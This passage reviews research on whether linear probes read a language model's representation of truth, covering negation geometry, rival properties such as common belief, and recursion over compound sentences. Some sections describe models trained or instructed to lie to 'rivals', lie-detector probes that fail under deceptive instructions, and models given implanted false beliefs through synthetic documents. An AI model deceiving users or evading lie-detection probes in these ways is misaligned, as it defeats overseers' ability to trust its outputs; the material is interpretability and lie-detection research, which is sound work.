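Burns and colleagues' method uses no labels. It takes pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and looks for a probe p that makes this penalty small:

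(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The second is small when one of the scores is close to 0, which rules out a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. But a probe can also bring the whole penalty to zero by giving 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by rescaling the activations of the two groups separately. The rescaling didn't work on Levinstein and Herrmann's sentences. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and it was right about 55% of the time. Accuracy stayed between 50% and 57% across all their runs.

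These failures concern particular probes, and better training data can fix at least some of them. Marks and Tegmark got good transfer to negated statements by training on both affirmative and negated ones, and Bürger and colleagues later found that such training separates truth from a second direction that depends on whether a sentence is negated. Levinstein and Herrmann expected more varied data to produce better probes, but their larger objection was that no amount of such data would single out truth.

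### Rival properties that fit the same labels

To train a probe on labels, researchers need statements they can label with confidence, and these tend to be ones that nearly everyone accepts or rejects and that anyone can check. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would fit such labels as well as truth does, or nearly as well: being true and commonly believed, being true and easy to verify online, being either true or asserted in textbooks, and being accepted by scientists. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) makes a similar point about common belief and adds another possibility, what a person mentioned in the text would believe. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their own data, which consist of simple, uncontroversial statements, cannot separate truth from being commonly believed or verifiable.

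The argument doesn't depend on which rival we choose:

1. Fitting a probe uses only the activations of the training statements and their labels.
2. If truth and common belief agree on every training statement, labelling by truth and labelling by common belief produce the same labels.
3. The same activations, labels and fitting method produce the same weights. So the "truth probe" and the "common-belief probe" are one probe with two names.
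4. On a test statement where truth and common belief agree, the probe's verdict is right under both names or wrong under both.
5. So only statements where truth and common belief disagree can give evidence about which of them the probe follows.

Training a probe to give consistent scores, instead of training it on labels, can't single out truth either. The scores for "x is true" and "x is not true" should add up to 1, but so should the scores for "x is commonly believed" and "x is not commonly believed". Levinstein and Herrmann show that the same holds for combinations, such as being true and commonly believed.

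The argument leaves open whether existing probes follow truth or common belief. A probe may well follow truth even though its training data could not guarantee it. The argument also applies to every classifier, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many properties. A truth probe might follow the property of being true and under a thousand words long, for example, but the alternatives worth taking seriously are those that a language model would benefit from encoding. Common belief is one of them, because representing what people believe helps a model predict what they write.

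Tarski's definition also limits the worry that a probe tracks something that only accompanies truth. Any two definitions that satisfy Convention T apply to the same sentences, and the match requirement is only that a probe pick out those sentences. A probe that tracks some other property still meets the requirement if that property agrees with truth on every sentence. Common belief fails this condition because people are sometimes wrong.

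### When truth and the expected answer coincide

With natural statements, we rarely know exactly how often truth matches another property that a probe might be tracking instead. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the two always match in one situation and never match in another. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1. A user then asks for it and claims to be either an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one.

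| User | Secret value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

The model answers with a letter, and the code linking letters to values changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting which letter comes next. In the ally rows, the secret value and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe trained only on those rows is both a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe, as in the third step of the argument.

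Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with value 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case with value 0. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, which had been trained with rewards for deceiving rivals and lied on every rival trial. At the last layer, the probe trained on allies scored 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on allies and rivals together, with the secret value as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. Someone who took the first probe for a truth probe might wrongly have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

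The activations must contain something more direct about the secret value than the prescribed answer and the user's role. The table shows that the value equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. No weighted sum of answer and role gives that pattern, so the second probe can't have worked by combining the two. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the mixed training set had about 700 examples and the ally set about 350, and Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal numbers.

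The prompt also states the secret value, so the mixed probe may be reading a retained copy of one word. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4. That delay counts against simple copying. But this model lied on only some of the rival trials, and Jayabahu's attempts to train a model to deceive reliably about an inferred value all failed.

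High scores on ally trials did not show whether a probe would work on rival trials. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe fitted under one version of the instructions with a probe carried over from another version. Both were perfect on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Training on ally trials does not always produce a reversed probe. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was, probes trained this way scored 0.815 and 0.969. The ally labels alone do not determine whether a probe will be reversed, and the result varies with the model and prompt.

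The mixed probe was better than the ally probe at detecting truth, but its direction had less effect on the model's answers. In the Gemma model with instructions to deceive, shifts along the mixed probe's direction at layer 32 moved the share of truthful answers when the value was 1 only between .37 and .52, while shifts along the ally probe's direction moved it between .16 and .93. As with probable text, how well a direction sorts statements does not determine how strongly it changes answers.

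### The same problem in existing probes

Jayabahu invented the game to show the ambiguity, and does not claim that it explains why other researchers' probes fail. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It introduces three datasets in which truth conflicts with a rival property. In one, earlier examples make the false answer more probable. In another, the model plays a character with a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. In the third, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction, for example by using round brackets instead of square ones, while the wrong answer follows it.

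A probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's city and translation statements, with their negations, scored .982 on Llama 3.3 70B when truth conflicted with probability. This supports Marks and Tegmark's claim that such probes measure more than how probable the text is. The probe scored only .621 when truth conflicted with the character's belief. It scored .070 when truth conflicted with obedience to instructions, which means it nearly always ranked the wrong but obedient answer higher. A version trained on chats scored .105 on that last test, so an unfamiliar chat format doesn't explain the failure. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below chance on it.

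Von Klinski and colleagues then added training examples with instructions to give the false answer but labels that still follow the facts. The new probe scored 1.000 on all three tests and .976 on a much larger set of answers in which models had played flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters at odds with the facts.

This remedy follows from the argument, and it works for the rivals that the researchers thought of, but there are probably others. On a newer Gemma model, a probe based on asking the model whether it has just lied passed all three tests almost perfectly, but scored only .171 when true and false answers both appeared under a character's instructions. For the set with characters, von Klinski and colleagues also kept only questions that the models ordinarily answer correctly. On those questions, the true answer is also the one the model would give by default, so the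 .976 doesn't show whether the new probe follows truth or the model's default answer.

### Different words for the same fact

If two sentences have the same truth value but a probe classifies them differently, it must have misclassified one of them. Researchers can therefore test the match requirement by rewording statements, without first finding a rival property.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, rearranging the words to sound like Yoda, translating them into French and Spanish, and negating them. They trained new probes on each altered set, so a poor result suggests that the activations no longer separate true from false, not just that an old probe failed to transfer. On the unaltered versions of Azaria and Mitchell's statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least .96. Their performance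 fell steadily as typos, punctuation and word order made the text less probable for the model. Translation reduced performance more than its effect on probability would predict.

There was almost no decline for Gemma-3 4B, and the decline was steepest for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested, so scale did not prevent it. Negation barely hurt the performance of the newly trained nonlinear probes. Haller and colleagues conclude that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found on negated sentences came from how the probes were trained, because the models' activations still separated true sentences from false ones.

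A typo can also destroy information. If it garbles a city's name, the model, and perhaps a careful human reader, may be unable to tell which city the sentence is about. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes are unnatural. They did not test ordinary paraphrases because paraphrasing is hard to automate without changing the meaning.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, came closer to testing it. They took 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in the style of a textbook, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet prose. They trained linear probes on the textbook versions only and tested them on different facts in all four styles. Across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the average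 AUROC was .775 for textbook prose and about .095 lower for the other styles. It fell by only .03 when the probes were tested on medical specialties outside the training data.

Mishra and colleagues call the truth direction "largely robust" to style. The clinical notes and casual versions were far less probable as text than the originals, so improbable wording alone doesn't ruin a probe. But these probes started only .275 above chance and lost .095, about a third of that margin. The result weighs against Haller and colleagues, but it doesn't show that wording makes no difference.

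The two studies also used different activations. Haller and colleagues read the activation at the end of a bare statement, while Mishra and colleagues asked the model whether an answer was medically correct and read the activation at the end of the question. On the two largest models, the probability that the model would reply "Yes" indicated correctness about as well as the probe did. The probe may therefore have been detecting the reply the model was about to give, which is the rival explanation from Jayabahu's game. Changes of style could affect that reply less than they affect a judgment the model forms without being asked.

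Changing the exam lowered the probes' scores more than changing the style did. The textbook probes' scores fell by .12 on one other set of medical questions and by .21 on another, MedMCQA, where they scored between .52 and .60. Rewriting 100 of the MedMCQA questions in the style of the original exam made no difference. Mishra and colleagues also reject topic and style as explanations, and suspect the way the wrong answers were written. If the MedMCQA examiners wrote more plausible wrong answers, a probe that partly tracked plausibility would score lower on their questions, but nobody has yet measured how plausible the wrong answers are.

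### True statements that most people disbelieve

Of the things a probe might pick out instead of truth, common belief is the hardest to rule out with the usual datasets. Statements on which common belief is wrong would help. For example, many people think that bats are blind, but bats can see.

| | Widely believed | Widely disbelieved |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France. | Bats can see. |
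| False | Bats are blind. | Paris is in Japan. |

Most training statements are like the two about Paris, in that truth and common belief agree. A probe that follows truth should give "Bats can see" a high score and "Bats are blind" a low one, while a probe that follows common belief should do the reverse. TruthfulQA, the set of questions about misconceptions that Li and colleagues used, has many false statements that people believe. Many of the true corrections contain "not" or "no", so a test that used them would have to control for negation.

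Nobody appears to have published a probe test built around truths that most people now reject. The closest is a dataset from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), which compares present-day truth with what people believed in the past. For each of 15 historical characters, the dataset has 120 true statements that the character would probably have rejected and 120 false ones that the character would have accepted. One of the false statements for Darwin is that light waves travel through an invisible substance called the aether.

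Sturgeon and colleagues found a direction in Llama 3.3 70B that separates falsehoods a past era accepted from falsehoods it rejected. Its cosine similarity with the truth direction was −0.003, about what we would expect of two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. So the truth probe was not tracking the beliefs of past eras, but it could still be tracking present-day beliefs, because people today accept the dataset's truths and reject its falsehoods.

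Falsehoods that past eras accepted scored higher than ordinary falsehoods. On a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, these averaged .43 in models trained to play the characters. Only .05 of that came from the training. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a probe trained on plain facts may measure something other than truth, such as coherence or likelihood, when applied to falsehoods that sound plausible.

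Even with a proper set of disbelieved truths, a probe's scores would need careful interpretation. If a model has learned that bats are blind, a low score for "Bats can see" may accurately reflect the model's mistake. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general point with the sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo". We can label it false by checking a map, but the map doesn't show how the model classifies it. Testing only on facts that the model states correctly would remove this doubt, but truth would then match the model's default answers on every test item.

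Expert opinion would also remain a possible explanation of what the probe tracks. We can label "Bats can see" as true because zoologists have established it, and a probe that tracked what zoologists accept would give it a high score. To separate truth from expert opinion, we would need truths that experts deny, but we can't collect those while experts are our source for the labels. Old expert errors are available, but modern models have also been trained on the corrections. Games like Jayabahu's avoid the problem because the experimenter decides what is true, but they cover only a few artificial facts.

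Researchers can also change a model's training data. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on synthetic documents that present false claims as fact. When truth probes were applied to multiple-choice answers about those claims, they largely scored the implanted falsehoods as true, and did so to a lesser degree in ordinary chats. Even a probe that read such a model's verdicts perfectly would fail the match requirement on the implanted claims, because those verdicts would be false.

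## Negation, conjunction and the recursive part of the definition

The recursion requirement is that verdicts on a sentence's parts determine the verdict on the whole. "Not" is the simplest test of this requirement because it applies to a single sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes often got negated sentences wrong, but probes trained on both affirmative and negated sentences get most negated ones right. What we can infer about the model from this success depends on how much of the negation a linear probe could handle by itself.

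### Why a linear probe cannot negate

Suppose the activation at the end of a sentence records only two values, a and n. Let a = 1 if the city and the country belong together, as Paris and France do, and 0 otherwise. Let n = 1 if the sentence contains "not", and 0 otherwise.

| Sentence | a | n | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Paris is in Japan. | 0 | 0 | no |
| Paris is not in Japan. | 0 | 1 | yes |
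| Paris is not in France. | 1 | 1 | no |

A sentence is true when exactly one of the two numbers, a and n, is 1. This is the logical operation "exclusive or", written a XOR n.

A linear probe on this activation computes αa + βn + c and classes the sentence as true if the total is above zero. To get all four sentences right, it would need:

1. α + c > 0, for "Paris is in France"
2. c ≤ 0, for "Paris is in Japan"
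3. β + c > 0, for "Paris is not in Japan"
4. α + β + c ≤ 0, for "Paris is not in France"

Adding the first and third inequalities gives α + β + 2c > 0. Adding the second and fourth gives α + β + 2c ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no weights satisfy all four inequalities. Extra coordinates don't help if the activation is a fixed vector plus a times one direction plus n times another, because any weighted sum of its 4,096 coordinates still reduces to αa + βn + c.

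The probe could succeed if the activation also contained the product of a and n, which is 1 only for "Paris is not in France". Then a + n − 2an equals 1 for the two true sentences and 0 for the two false ones. But a weighted sum can't multiply a by n, so the model's layers have to do that. A linear probe that handles negation must therefore be reading something the model has already computed, so any recursion happens in the model rather than in the probe.

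A linear probe can compute "and" and "or" itself if the activation encodes the truth values of a sentence's two parts separately, even when the model has not combined them. Let p and q be 1 if the corresponding parts are true and 0 if they are false. The sum p + q is above 1.5 only when both parts are true, and above 0.5 when at least one is. Success on "and" is therefore weaker evidence about the model than success on "not".

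### Two directions for truth

*Truth is Universal* describes how the result of negation appears in a model's activations. Bürger and colleagues used sentences on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and inventors, and a negated version of each sentence. They recorded activations at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and fitted them with this formula:

activation ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the set of sentences, τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The fit gives two directions. Along t_G, the general truth direction, true sentences lie further than false ones, whether they are affirmative or negated. Along t_P, the polarity-sensitive direction, true sentences lie further than false ones if they are affirmative, and the order reverses if they are negated.

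The product τp is 1 for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. It is −1 for both sentences about Japan. So t_P tracks whether the city is in the country (the variable a in the worked example), while t_G tracks a XOR n.

On topics left out of the fit, t_G separated true from false sentences with an AUROC close to 1, for both affirmative and negated sentences. The AUROC for t_P was close to 1 for affirmative sentences and close to 0 for negated ones. A classifier based mainly on t_G was 93.9% accurate on new topics, and ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture of sentences reached 94.6%. Finding the general direction therefore depends more on varied training data than on a special method. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in five other models.

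The formula also explains why probes trained only on affirmative sentences fail. True and false affirmative sentences differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so the difference of means points along t_G + t_P. True and false negated sentences differ by 2(t_G − t_P). The gap between their scores is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the gap is negative and the probe scores false negated sentences higher than true ones. If t_P and t_G are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated sentences from false ones. As an invented example, let μ = 0, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). The probe trained on affirmative sentences then has the direction (1, 2).

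| Sentence | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan. (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

### How the verdict changes from layer to layer

Poulis and colleagues measured both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of Bürger and colleagues' main model. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share was falling. The performance of a probe trained on affirmative city sentences changed across layers as the formula predicts. In layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, but in the middle layers it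 began to rank them correctly. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions belongs to a transitional stage of the model's processing, which Bürger and colleagues happened to observe at layer 12.

A recursive process would also go in this order, first computing whether "Paris is in France" is true and then whether its negation is. But t_P may not record whether the sentence without "not" is true. If it did, true and false comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" should separate along t_P, because they contain no "not". Bürger and colleagues found that they separate along t_G but not along t_P. The close association that Marks and Tegmark described fits this result better, since "fifty-one" and "sixty-seven" aren't linked in the way that "Paris" and "France" are. In the early layers, then, the model may have linked Paris with France without having computed whether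 any sentence is true.

The XOR might also be an accident. The post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, on an AI alignment research forum, started a discussion of XORs that probes can find although the model has no apparent use for them, such as whether a statement is true XOR whether "banana" is present. One commenter suggested that a model records one feature slightly differently when another is present, and that a probe can detect this small but systematic difference. Another pointed out that an XOR with "not" is different because a model may need it to capture what "not" does. The participants expected accidental XORs to be weak. The general truth direction accounts for a third of the truth-related variation in layer 12 and more in later layers, so it is unlikely to be an accident.

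### Which models pass the negation test

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier failures on negation came from the models, not the probes. In eight Llama models, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative sentences and tested them on negations of the same sentences. A probe passed on a topic if its AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model (base and chat or instruct versions) | Topics passed, out of six |
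|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, both versions | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, both versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. The trend is clear, but a probe can pass their test with an AUROC just above 0.5, which is barely better than chance, and they tested each model at only one layer. By Bürger and colleagues' formula, a difference-of-means probe passes whenever t_G is longer than t_P at that layer. Bao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two about equal in length, so a probe at a later layer might have passed on more topics. Llama-2-13B-chat failed on two topics, yet Bürger and colleagues found a general truth direction in it by training on affirmative and negated sentences together. A model that fails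 this test may therefore still represent whether negated sentences are true.

The smallest model, Llama-2-7B, may lack a representation of truth that is shared across topics and that negation could reverse. Its representations of true and false sentences separated noticeably only for Spanish translations.

To check whether probes could produce a truth direction by themselves, Bao and colleagues also replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained probes on sentences about animals. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, which shows that the separation between true and false sentences comes from what the model learned. The control used no negated sentences, so it doesn't test for accidental XORs.

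### Sentences with "and" and "or"

Researchers have also tested whether probes trained on simple sentences work on compounds, such as the claim that Al Ain City is in the United Arab Emirates and Jilin is in China. In the first version of *Truth is Universal*, the classifier based on t_G was 75.1% accurate on sentences with "and" or "or", compared with 70.2% for logistic regression and 69.7% for Burns and colleagues' method, which doesn't use labels. Bao and colleagues' probes on Llama-3.1-8B all scored above 0.5, and on three topics the probes did better with "and" than with "or". Bao and colleagues suggest that "or" is harder for the model to interpret.

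These results are hard to interpret without knowing how well a much cruder model would do, such as one that ignores "and" and "or" and only counts how many parts are true. Its score would depend on how Bürger and colleagues built their sentences. In their "and" sentences, both parts are true half of the time, exactly one is true about 41% of the time, and neither is true about 9% of the time. Most of their "or" sentences offer two answers to one question, such as Azerbaijan or Russia as the location of Korla. In these, one part is true half of the time and neither is true the other half.

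If the probe requires both parts of a sentence to be true, the counter gets every "and" sentence right and about half of the "or" sentences, averaging roughly 76%. If one true part is enough, it gets every "or" sentence right and about 59% of the "and" sentences, averaging roughly 79%. The reported 75.1% is no better than either. Real probes also make mistakes about simple sentences and can set the dividing line in the wrong place, so the figure doesn't show that the model is only counting, but it isn't evidence that the model is doing more, either.

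AUROC does not reveal the problem, because it measures only ranking within one set of sentences. The counter would score a perfect 1 on each set, "and" or "or". Even a probe that ignored the first part of each sentence would score about 0.79 on "and" sentences and 0.75 on most sets of "or" sentences. That probe would pass Bao and colleagues' test and do slightly better on "and" than on "or", as their probes did on three topics.

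A better test would take a true part and a false part and join them with "and" in one sentence and "or" in another. The "or" sentence would be true and the "and" sentence false, but a probe that only counts true parts would give both the same score. None of these studies reports this comparison.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that probes on Llama-3.1-8B were most accurate at layer 16 on a mixture of compound sentences and open-domain facts, two layers later than on simple template sentences. The model may need the extra layers to combine the truth values of a compound sentence's parts, but the harder facts in the mixture could also explain the difference.

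### When a verdict needs intermediate results

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis and colleagues, April 2026) examines how well probes work as judging a sentence takes more steps. Some of its tasks require one or two known facts, while others require counting or arithmetic.

| Task | Example | Result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, its negation, or two facts with "and" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | AUROC near 1 from early or middle layers |
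| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | about 1, with a similar pattern across layers |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | about 0.8, and only in late layers |
| Arithmetic with one operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | strong, but only in late layers |
| Arithmetic with three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. | true and false largely mixed at layer 25 |

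The result for five cities comes from a probe trained on that same task. A probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on five-city lists at layer 25, and a probe trained on two-operation arithmetic stayed below 0.65 on three-operation arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues also tested lists of three and four cities, and nearly all of the decline occurred between two cities and three.

They attribute the boundary to the need for real counting, since with two cities the model only has to check that both are in the country. That is plausible, but the limits of a linear probe would also produce a boundary in the same place. "Exactly two of these two" means "both", which a probe can work out from a weighted sum of separate verdicts on the cities, as with "and". No weighted sum of separate verdicts works for "exactly two of these three". If the first city is in the country and the second isn't, the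 sentence is true only if the third is, so the third verdict needs a positive weight. If the first two are both in the country, the sentence is true only if the third isn't, so the same verdict needs a negative weight.

On either explanation, the model represents the truth value of counting sentences less clearly than that of negations. This matters for the recursion requirement because a sentence that counts over a list is equivalent to a compound sentence. "Exactly two of these five cities are in Germany" amounts to ten alternatives joined by "or", one for each pair of cities, each stating that the two cities in the pair are in Germany and the other three are not. Tarski's clauses apply to it in the same way as to any other sentence.

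Asking the model whether a statement is correct before giving the statement improved transfer in some cases. With this prompt, layer 25 probes trained on one-operation arithmetic scored 1.0 on the simple factual sentences, up from 0.96. Probes trained on two operations, which had transferred weakly, scored 0.96. Transfer to the longer counting tasks stayed poor.

Two gaps limit what the study shows about recursion. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so when a model scored badly, we can't tell whether it did not represent the right verdict or represented it in a form the probe couldn't read. They also read only the final position, and harder sentences were longer. All four models had between 2 and 9 billion weights, probably far fewer than the strongest current models have.

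### From a premise to what follows from it

The experiments so far show which verdicts a probe can read, but not whether one verdict causes another. The most direct evidence on that comes from pairs of separate sentences. If a prompt describes a picture as "Four children are playing in some water" (the premise), a model should become more confident that the children in it are wet (the hypothesis). In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues built prompts that labelled such a premise correct or incorrect, then measured a probe's score for the hypothesis.

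They used picture descriptions and school science questions. These are average scores for Llama-2-7B, with a difference-of-means probe trained on hypotheses without premises:

| Premise | Science: hypothesis that follows | Science: hypothesis that conflicts | Pictures: hypothesis that follows | Pictures: hypothesis that conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt calls it correct | .71 | .31 | .60 | .39 |
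| The prompt calls it incorrect | .54 | .46 | .61 | .39 |

Labeling the premises incorrect in the prompt removed most of their effect on the probe for the science questions, but labeling the description incorrect made no difference for the pictures. The model, or at least this probe, did not distinguish a denied description from an asserted one, whereas a clause for "not" requires a sentence and its negation to have opposite truth values.

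Irrelevant premises also distorted the probe's score. An unrelated premise typically moved the score 0.79 times as far as the relevant one did with science questions, and slightly further than the relevant one with pictures. Training the probe with premises present lowered these ratios to about 0.6 and 0.7, respectively.

Schouten and colleagues then intervened on the premise, using Llama-2-13B and the science questions. For premises that the prompt called correct, they shifted the activations over the word "correct" and the following full stop towards "false" in layers 8 to 14. The scores of hypotheses that follow from the premises fell by at most about ten percentage points, and the scores of conflicting hypotheses rose. If the shift had simply carried over to later positions, it would have moved both kinds of score the same way. So a hypothesis's score depended in part on where the premise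 lay along the truth direction, and the direction of the effect depended on how the two sentences were related.

This is causal evidence that one verdict affects another, but a premise is not a part of its hypothesis. The children could be wet from rain even if the description is false, so a false premise should only make the hypothesis less certain. In Tarski's clause for "not", the truth value of the part determines the truth value of the whole, so the matching intervention on a negated sentence should reverse its verdict rather than move it by ten points.

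### What "not" does to a model's answers

A model can process a negation correctly in its middle layers and still answer wrongly. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong next word. The right word was more probable in 92% to 97% of affirmative prompts, but in only 45% to 58% of negated ones. Adding the negation still shifted the probabilities in the right direction at least 95% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues stopped attention in the later layers from bringing in information from earlier words, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. Those layers had been favouring words that tend to occur with words in the prompt, such as "bird" with "fly".

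Newer models have a similar problem. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37% to 71% of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did to the question without "not". A person might take the "not" in such an odd question for a slip, but the models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it. If they were using their verdict on "Madrid is the capital of Spain" to reject Madrid, greater confidence should have made them repeat it less often.

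The two studies disagree about the mechanism. Zhou and colleagues find that the model mainly builds a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid", and that it suppresses "gas" to a lesser extent. Yoon and colleagues find that the model suppresses "Madrid" and promotes a favourite alternative such as "Paris". They also find that "not" adds roughly the same direction to the activation at the end of the prompt, whatever the question is about. Subtracting this direction in Gemma-3-12B restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. We would expect such a consistent contribution if the model had a general rule for "not".

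Unlike Tarski's clause for negation, neither mechanism reverses a truth value. Something that isn't a gas need not be a solid or a liquid, and rejecting Madrid doesn't pick out Paris. But these experiments study how a model predicts the next word, and it may evaluate complete statements differently.

### What would count as recursion

Tarski's clauses can be reapplied to their own results, so one test is to give a probe more and more deeply nested sentences. A probe trained on simple sentences and single negations should also correctly classify "It is not the case that Paris is in France and Tokyo is not in Japan" and sentences with further layers of "not", "and" and "or". None of the probe studies above tested a negation inside another compound.

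A recursive model can still make errors. If each level of nesting has an independent 5% chance of reversing the verdict, accuracy at depth d is (1 + 0.9^d)/2, which is 95% at depth one, about 80% at depth five and 67% at depth ten. A gradual decline like this would fit an imperfect recursive process, whereas a sudden drop to chance just beyond the training examples would suggest a rule that works only for those examples.

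Transformers can evaluate nested formulas in principle. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) constructs a transformer in which two layers evaluate all the parts at one level of nesting, so 32 layers are enough for 16 levels. Other constructions reuse the same layers in a loop. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), each pass replaces the innermost parts with their truth values. In *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026), t passes are enough to store the value of every part up to 2^t levels deep, each at its own position. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that language models learn them.

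*The Parallelism Tradeoff* places the problems that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve in a class called TC⁰. As *Circuit Complexity Bounds for RoPE-based Transformer Architecture* (2024) explains, evaluating arbitrary formulas of this kind is complete for a class called NC¹, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class. Unless every problem in NC¹ is also in TC⁰, no such transformer can evaluate every formula in a single run. People can't follow a thousand nested negations in their heads either, so it would be unreasonable to require a model to handle unlimited depth.

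Even if a probe scored compound sentences correctly, we would not know whether the truth values the model represents for the parts determine the one it represents for the whole. To find out, we would have to change the value for a part and check whether the value for the whole changes. This is difficult in "Paris is not in France" and "It is not the case that Paris is in France", because "not" comes before the inner sentence is complete, so no position represents the truth value of "Paris is in France" alone. The change could be tried in "The statement that Paris is in France is false", where the inner sentence ends before "false". It could also be tried in most sentences with "and" or "or", because the first part usually ends before the connective.

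Suppose we shift the first part of such a sentence along the truth direction, from false to true. The effect should depend on the connective and on the second part:

| Second part | Whole sentence with "and" | Whole sentence with "or" |
|---|---|---|
| true | changes from false to true | stays true |
| false | stays false | changes from false to true |

A model that only counted true parts would show the same increase in all four cases. Nobody appears to have published this experiment with a truth probe.

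The closest causal work on connectives is *A Implies B* (2024), which studies how language models solve small logic puzzles. A puzzle might state that A and B together imply C, that D implies E, that A is true and that B is false, and then ask about C. Changing the question from C to E should make the model use a different rule and different facts. The researchers transferred activations between two such runs to look for the components that the model uses to find the relevant rule, then find the relevant facts, and then reach a decision. The prompt supplies the truth values of the simple sentences, so the model doesn't have to judge them. The test also measures only which fact the model names first in its written answer. It can therefore show that the model selects the right simple sentences, but not that their truth values determine its verdict on the compound sentence.

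## Names, predicates and variables inside the model

To meet the parts requirement, a model must assign a semantic value to each name and predicate, rather than look up "Lyon is in France" in a memorised list.

Information in a transformer flows only forward, so when "Lyon" opens a text, its activations are the same whether the next words are "is in France" or "is a city". Marks and Tegmark's experiment with Chicago and Toronto suggests that such activations affect the model's verdict. They moved over an activation from "Toronto", taken before the words "is in Canada", and it still pushed the answer towards TRUE. But a model that had memorised a list of sentences would react the same way, because it would now look up the one about Toronto. To tell whether the model uses such a list, we need to know how it gets from the name to the verdict.

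### Recalling an attribute and comparing it

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out one possible route in full for their one-layer transformer. Each training example has four tokens, in the order subject, attribute, second subject, second attribute. Each subject, such as "the capital of France", is a single token with one correct attribute, in this case "Paris". In a fraction ρ of the examples both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random.

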